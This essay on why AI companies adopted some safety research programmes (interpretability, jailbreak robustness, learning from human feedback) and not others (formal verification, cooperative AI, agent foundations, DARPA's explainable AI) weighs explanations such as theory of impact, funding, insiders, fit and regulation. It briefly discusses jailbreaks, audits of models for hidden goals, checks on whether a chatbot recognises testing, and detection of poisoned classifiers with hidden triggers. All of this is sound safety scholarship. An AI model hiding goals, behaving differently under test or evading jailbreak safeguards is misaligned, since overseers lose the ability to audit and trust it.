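In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether higher scores on safety tests reflected progress on safety or just more capable models. They collected many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score for each model that captured as much of the difference between models as possible. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test.

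Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where each *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a truthfulness test. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and a company could raise its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model. If the same models ranked 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 at resisting jailbreaks, the squared differences would add up to 26, and ρ would be −0.3. Greater capability would then be no help against jailbreaks.

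Many of the safety tests closely tracked capability, but the results for robustness depended on the kind of attack. Scores on older language tests, in which researchers choose or alter questions to trip models up, mostly rose with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, the kind of robustness that companies most need for their safeguards, did not. Neither did resistance to the tiny changes in pictures that Szegedy and colleagues had discovered.

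Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems that don't go away as models become more capable. This is sensible advice for dividing up research money, but a high correlation with capability doesn't make a property unimportant. Truthfulness, for example, matters even if it improves without special effort. The 2024 figures also describe models from that time, and the correlations can change. If the companies with the most capable models begin to train hardest against jailbreaks, resistance to jailbreaks will correlate with capability even though neither causes the other.

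They still help to answer the critics. Anthropic's classifiers use extra computing power and refuse some harmless requests, which makes the product slightly worse for ordinary users. OpenAI has said publicly that its stricter evidence requirements slow down releases. Neither company gets a more capable model this way, but both can release models that their frameworks would otherwise block, which is very valuable commercially. Interpretability can benefit a company more directly, as it did when Anthropic traced answers in the wrong language to faulty training data. A proof about a large model would offer neither benefit yet, because no framework requires one and no verifier can produce one.

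## What best explains the different outcomes?

Six factors could plausibly explain why AI companies rely on adversarial robustness and use interpretability but do little with formal verification or cooperative AI. The programmes they use may have had a better theory of impact, more money, influential supporters inside the companies, or methods that suited language models and products. Regulators may have demanded them, or the programmes may have been lucky early on.

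The order of events is the best test of these explanations. If a programme received its large grants after companies had adopted it, the grants can't have caused the adoption. But four programmes are a small sample, so it helps to include three others with different histories.

### Three more programmes

According to the July 2026 genealogy of AI safety, some lines of research rise (as interpretability has), some fade, and some become so ordinary that people stop thinking of them as safety research.

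Learning from human feedback was absorbed in this last way. People compare two of a model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to give the one people prefer a higher score. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and other safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that this could teach a system goals that nobody knew how to write down. By the genealogy's count, papers on this and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Companies now train nearly all chatbots this way.

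Agent foundations faded. Its researchers try to describe an ideal agent mathematically before anyone builds one. They might ask how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made such questions its main work in 2013, but moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The genealogy lists no other event in this line of research after 2021.

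DARPA's explainable AI programme (XAI) studied much the same subject as interpretability but never had the same place in AI safety. It began in May 2017 with 11 teams building explainable systems and one studying the psychology of explanation (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). Some teams looked for understandable features inside neural networks, as Olah's group did. But DARPA wanted to help the people who use AI systems, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation.

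The teams therefore tested their explanations on people. Matt Turek, who later managed the programme, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Explanations were most helpful when the AI system was wrong, and they improved people's performance only on tasks hard enough that people needed the help. The programme ended in 2021.

The genealogy's three outcomes (rising, absorbed and faded) don't cover all four main programmes. Interpretability is rising. Adversarial robustness is rising too, but it is also partly absorbed, since security companies now sell it as an ordinary product. Formal verification and cooperative AI haven't faded, but they haven't found much use either. The genealogy measures attention, mainly through events and papers, rather than use.

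### A better theory of impact

The most flattering explanation is that companies chose the research with the most convincing route to preventing harm. If so, we would expect the successful programmes to have had a good theory of impact before companies used them, and programmes with weak theories to have gone unused.

Interpretability fits this explanation well. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019 after long discussions with Olah, lists four ways interpretability could make AI safer. Olah considered auditing the most important. Developers would inspect a model before deployment, and if it had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and try again.

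Olah's team at OpenAI was already measuring its progress with an auditing game. One researcher would alter an image classifier, perhaps to make it label any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. Another would try to work out the change by inspecting the network, without looking at examples of its mistakes. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was a harder version. Later that year the company audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, so the theory preceded the practice by about six years.

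Adversarial robustness is a counterexample to this explanation. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real attacker who fit the field's standard threat model, yet companies now depend on this programme more than on any of the other three. Formal verification is a counterexample of the opposite kind, because its advocates had a clear theory by 2015 but companies depend on it less than on adversarial robustness. DARPA's XAI programme also had a complete theory, in which explanations would help analysts make better decisions.

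Requiring a theory to specify someone who can act on the results with existing tools could save the explanation by ruling out proofs about large models, which no verifier can produce. The explanation would then depend mostly on whether a programme's methods work on current models, which is a different explanation.

### More money

Funding may explain the different outcomes, because well-funded programmes can hire better people and build better tools. If so, large sums should have arrived before adoption, and the best-funded programmes should have been adopted most widely.

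Larger grants tended, if anything, to go to the less widely used programmes. Formal verification and cooperative AI received larger commitments than interpretability did, and the military paid 12 XAI teams for four years. Agent foundations received large grants relative to its number of papers. The genealogy lists no grants specifically for learning from human feedback, the most widely used of the seven programmes.

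Company budgets match the outcomes better. But senior staff set those budgets, so budgets and influential insiders predict the same outcomes. Anthropic's history supports the explanation based on insiders, because its founders were already committed to interpretability when they set up the company and funded it.

### Supporters inside AI companies

Outsiders usually can't examine a commercial model's internals, run experiments during its training or take part in the decision to release it. A programme may therefore need supporters inside a company, preferably senior ones. This explanation predicts that companies with such supporters adopt a method earlier and take it further than competitors without them.

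Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, co-founded Anthropic, which has gone further than other companies in using interpretability for audits before a release. The researchers who developed learning from human feedback also worked at the companies that would use it. MIRI, by contrast, was an independent institute, and the XAI teams came mostly from universities and research contractors.

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) explain more generally how a small group can change a field. They compare new schools of thought to social movements and propose four conditions that help a new school succeed: high-status people complain about how the field works; the movement has access to money, jobs and equipment; it has places where members can meet possible recruits; and it presents its ideas in a way that appeals to people already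 in the field.

Interpretability met all four conditions before it had any part in releases. Olah was already well known when he complained that machine-learning researchers chased benchmark scores without understanding their systems. He helped launch *Distill* partly so that people doing a different kind of research could get academic credit and build careers. Anthropic provided jobs and models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) names the MATS training programme as an important entry point for people from outside machine learning. Researchers also had an appealing way to describe their work, which they compared to recovering a program's source code.

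But cooperative AI met most of the same conditions, with senior DeepMind researchers among its founders, a large endowment and contacts among AI company leaders. DeepMind also employed a formal verification team for years. Supporters inside AI companies may be necessary for a programme to come into wide use, since none of the seven did so without them, but they are clearly not enough.

In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel said that good new ideas are necessary but not enough, because their champions have to organise support. Organised support can build a research community, as it did for cooperative AI, but a company that wants to test its next model still needs a method that works on that model.

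### A fit with language models and products

Perhaps companies use whatever works on the systems they sell. If so, we would expect them to adopt a method soon after a suitable product appears, and to ignore the parts of a successful programme that don't suit their models.

What companies needed explains the outcome for adversarial robustness well. They began to need this research when they released chatbots, and they kept its adaptive attacks but had little use for proofs that tiny changes to an image wouldn't change a model's output. No other explanation accounts as easily for both the timing and the fact that companies used only part of the programme.

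Usefulness to developers also explains most of the other outcomes. People can say which of two answers they prefer without defining a good answer, so learning from human feedback suited chatbots immediately. Formal verification requires such a definition and can't handle networks as large as a chatbot's. Cooperative AI was of little use to companies while its agents played simple games on a grid, and companies began to run multi-agent tests once they had teams of agents. Agent foundations offered mathematics about ideal agents, which did little to help developers train or check a particular language model.

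Interpretability suits language models because researchers can read and change the activations of any network they have access to. It suits products less well. In the discussion of *A rocket interpretability analogy*, one person argued that nobody had yet used interpretability to greatly improve what AI systems can do. Another replied that Olah's work had shaped how a great many people think about neural networks, and had probably improved their systems indirectly. Both claims are hard to check. If the benefit is only indirect, a company that cared only about its product would have little reason to employ a large interpretability team.

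The main weakness of this explanation is that a good fit is easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. But some of the evidence was available early. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of networks is hard in the worst case. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Critch predicted that industry would pay for robustness. It would have been much harder to predict that companies would use tools that read a chatbot's activations to check whether it recognises when it is being tested.

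### Demand from regulators

Companies have to obey the law, and may comply early if they expect a new one. If regulators drove adoption, rules or credible plans for them should have come before companies changed their practices. Companies under the same rules should also have adopted similar methods.

Robustness is again the best case for the idea that rules created the research, since the European code of practice requires safeguards that withstand attackers. But Anthropic had already published its constitutional classifiers when the code appeared in July 2025, and had built them to meet its own safety framework. The company knew that European rules were coming, so those rules may have influenced it. Even so, the order of events better fits Critch's argument that research makes a rule feasible.

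This explanation and the one about fit both predict that companies would adopt robustness, so interpretability is more useful for telling them apart. Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 although no rule required it to. XAI shows that expecting demand from regulators is not enough. Turek lists policymakers and regulators among the people who would need explanations, to check that a system's decisions complied with their requirements, but this did not give XAI a role in decisions about releasing the most advanced models.

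Regulators found some results easier to use than others. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer studied a similar problem at a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, in the early twentieth century. Its patron, Annie Alexander, was a dedicated amateur naturalist, and its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment shapes evolution. Alexander and Grinnell depended on amateur collectors, hired field workers and university administrators, who all had their own aims.

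These people could work together because they shared things such as animal specimens, which Star and Griesemer call boundary objects. These are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. A collector might value a specimen as a fine example of a local bird, while Grinnell needed to know exactly where and when somebody had found it. They did not have to agree on why the bird mattered, but Grinnell gave everyone strict instructions for recording the details he needed.

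A security engineer sees a jailbreak as a flaw to fix, an alignment researcher sees it as evidence that training has not removed a dangerous ability, and a regulator can treat it as a sign that a company has not met its obligations. All three can see from the same conversation that the safeguard failed. A proof about a network with 13,000 parameters is much more precise, but people outside the field have to understand the specification before they can tell what the proof means for them.

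This helps explain how robustness spread to so many users, though not why it spread when it did. Almost invisible changes to pictures that fool a model were also easy to demonstrate to outsiders. They became famous, but resistance to them did not become a condition for releasing a system.

### Accident and early advantage

A small early lead can grow even if there was no good reason for it. Suppose two equally good methods have one researcher each, and each newcomer joins a method with probability equal to its share of existing researchers. The first newcomer is equally likely to join either. The second has a two-in-three chance of joining the larger group, and if that happens, the third has a three-in-four chance of joining it too. So all three newcomers join the same group half the time (2/3 × 3/4), compared with a quarter of the time if each tossed a coin. In the long run, a split of 90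 to 10 is as likely as an even one.

The history of interpretability contains several such accidents. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a "historical accident" that the mechanistic community began in computer vision and then moved to language without joining the researchers already there. It also mattered which organisations built the first powerful language models. Transformer points out that a university could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT, because training a language model then took only a few graphics processors. If one had, academic researchers might have had the best access to the most capable models.

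A programme may suit current AI partly by luck. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the algorithms behind deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge matrix multiplications they require. Graphics processors, designed for video games and films, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

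Formal verification may have lost out because of this lottery. Until the mid-1980s, most AI researchers built systems from logical rules, and they had programming languages well suited to the task. It is generally easier to prove something about explicit rules than about billions of numbers set by training. If rule-based systems had remained the leading approach, formal verification might now be central to AI safety.

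*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) adds that AI researchers made their most dramatic progress after outsiders began to set their goals and judge them by narrow tests. As a result, they concentrated on a single approach, building ever-larger deep-learning models, and a safety programme now has to suit that approach. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware. Even with faster verifiers, people would still have had to define harm.

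Formal verification had its own heading on an agenda in 2015, MIRI was working on agent foundations by 2013, and XAI began three years before the Circuits papers, but none of them kept its lead. This suggests that early advantage does not usually last. An early position inside an AI company seems to have helped more than an early start, though that again makes it hard to separate accident from the influence of insiders. Accident is also a hard explanation to disprove, because it can account for almost any result.

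### Comparing the explanations

The table shows what each programme had before companies started using it, or what it has had so far if they haven't. It leaves out rules, because none clearly came before a company's use of a method, and accident, because it isn't something a programme has or lacks.

| Programme | Clear theory of impact | Large grants | Supporters in AI companies | Suits language models | Outcome |
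|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Weak at first | Yes | Yes | Attacks do, proofs don't | Companies rely on it |
| Interpretability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Companies use it |
| Learning from human feedback | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary training |
| Formal verification | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Little use |
| Cooperative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only recently | Little use |
| Agent foundations | Partly | Some | Few | No | Faded |
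| DARPA's XAI | Yes, for users | Yes | Few | Partly | Ended in 2021 |

The outcomes best match how well each programme's methods suit language models, but this does not explain why companies differ. All 12 safety frameworks that METR compared include safeguards against misuse, which have to withstand attackers. Any company that trains its own models can do interpretability research, yet Anthropic produced roughly two-thirds of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found at three leading companies. Suitable methods may therefore make adoption possible, while influential insiders affect which companies adopt a programme first and how far they take it. A public threat such as jailbreaks reduces the need for insiders, because every company with a chatbot faces it.

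### Did the safety community cause interpretability's growth?

This account gives a large role to a few people who worried about advanced AI. Sceptics argue that these people joined a field that was growing anyway.

The sceptics have good evidence about the research itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe show that language researchers were studying the internals of neural networks by 2016. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the subject, started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the field's conferences, and interpretability had its own track at the main conference by 2020. Language researchers had also developed several methods that people now associate with the mechanistic community. One is activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's activations with those from another input to see whether its output changes. The mechanistic community's best-known guide credited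 this technique to a 2022 paper, but other researchers had used it on neural networks in 2020.

Language researchers complained that the mechanistic interpretability community was rediscovering their methods. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), members of that community replied that their more detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. Both groups now use many of the same techniques.

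Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older tradition, but they credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular again. They write that many of its members came from outside language research, drawn by the argument that understanding models more deeply could reduce an existential risk. Charities concerned about that risk had given millions of dollars in grants. Many language researchers then began to call their own work "mechanistic", which suggests that the safety community changed the field it had joined.

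*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how this community recruits people and spreads its ideas. They identify four main activities: building a community through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Their example is a computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on forums in the evenings. Such a student would probably have come across Olah's work but not DARPA's user studies. That helps explain why interpretability became part of AI safety and XAI did not, even though both had the same subject.

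However, a community like this can't make a method useful. Agent foundations faded even though it had the same forums and many of the same supporters.

XAI also gives a rough idea of how interpretability might have developed without the safety community. DARPA's teams had money and talented researchers, and they mostly produced explanations for users. But a group at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes when a hidden trigger appears. Turek reports that in September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated systems of the time did on their own. The task is close to an auditing game, though the motive was security rather than fear of misaligned AI. So people outside the safety community might eventually have thought of auditing language models for hidden goals.

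*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post from 2020, makes a similar case for safety research in general. It counts researchers outside the safety community and applies a discount because most of them have other aims. If 2,000 outsiders were each worth 5% of a dedicated safety researcher, they would contribute as much as 100 dedicated researchers. The result depends almost entirely on the discount. Critics doubted that people with other aims would help much with the core problems. That objection seems right so far for hidden goals in language models, because the first audits came from a company whose founders had worried about such goals for years.

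Customer demand doesn't easily explain why Anthropic did far more to study its models' internals than competitors with similar customers. This weakens another sceptical argument, that companies would have studied their models anyway because customers don't want to depend on something nobody understands. Most likely, the study of neural networks' internals would still have grown without the safety community, but more slowly, and audits for hidden goals before a release would have come later, though nobody can say how much later.

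The dependence could also become a weakness. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that the safety community may one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some funding. They expect other researchers to continue the work, as they did before the safety community arrived.

### How much can so few cases prove?

With only four programmes, an explanation can easily fit by luck. Companies use two of them and make little use of the other two. There are six ways to choose two programmes out of four, so a random choice would have a one-in-six chance of matching the outcomes. If six independent explanations were each no better than a random choice, the chance that at least one would match would be 1 − (5/6)^6, or about 67%.

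Including the three comparison cases makes a chance match less likely. Companies use three of the seven programmes, and there are 35 ways to pick three out of seven, so the chance that at least one of six random explanations would match falls to 1 − (34/35)^6, or about 16%. But this overstates the evidence, because the comparison cases were not chosen at random and their outcomes were known in advance. Someone who already knows the outcome can also stretch a word like "suits" to fit it. The explanations overlap too, since insiders control budgets and may choose methods that suit their products.

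Frickel similarly told Muehlhauser that detailed case studies in the sociology of science reveal little about the broader conditions in which movements arise and succeed, and that he wanted more studies comparing disciplines and countries. Comparing AI companies would be particularly useful here, because they build similar models but differ in who runs them and which laws they face.

Predictions would test these explanations more fairly than further accounts of the past. If fit matters most, companies will start requiring tests of how their agents deal with other companies' agents as these interactions become common, even where no senior employee has championed cooperative AI. They will still do without proofs about their largest models, however well funded formal verification is, until the methods can handle those models and someone can write the specification. If insiders matter most, one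 or two companies with influential supporters of cooperative AI will require multi-agent tests before release, and the others will be slow to follow.
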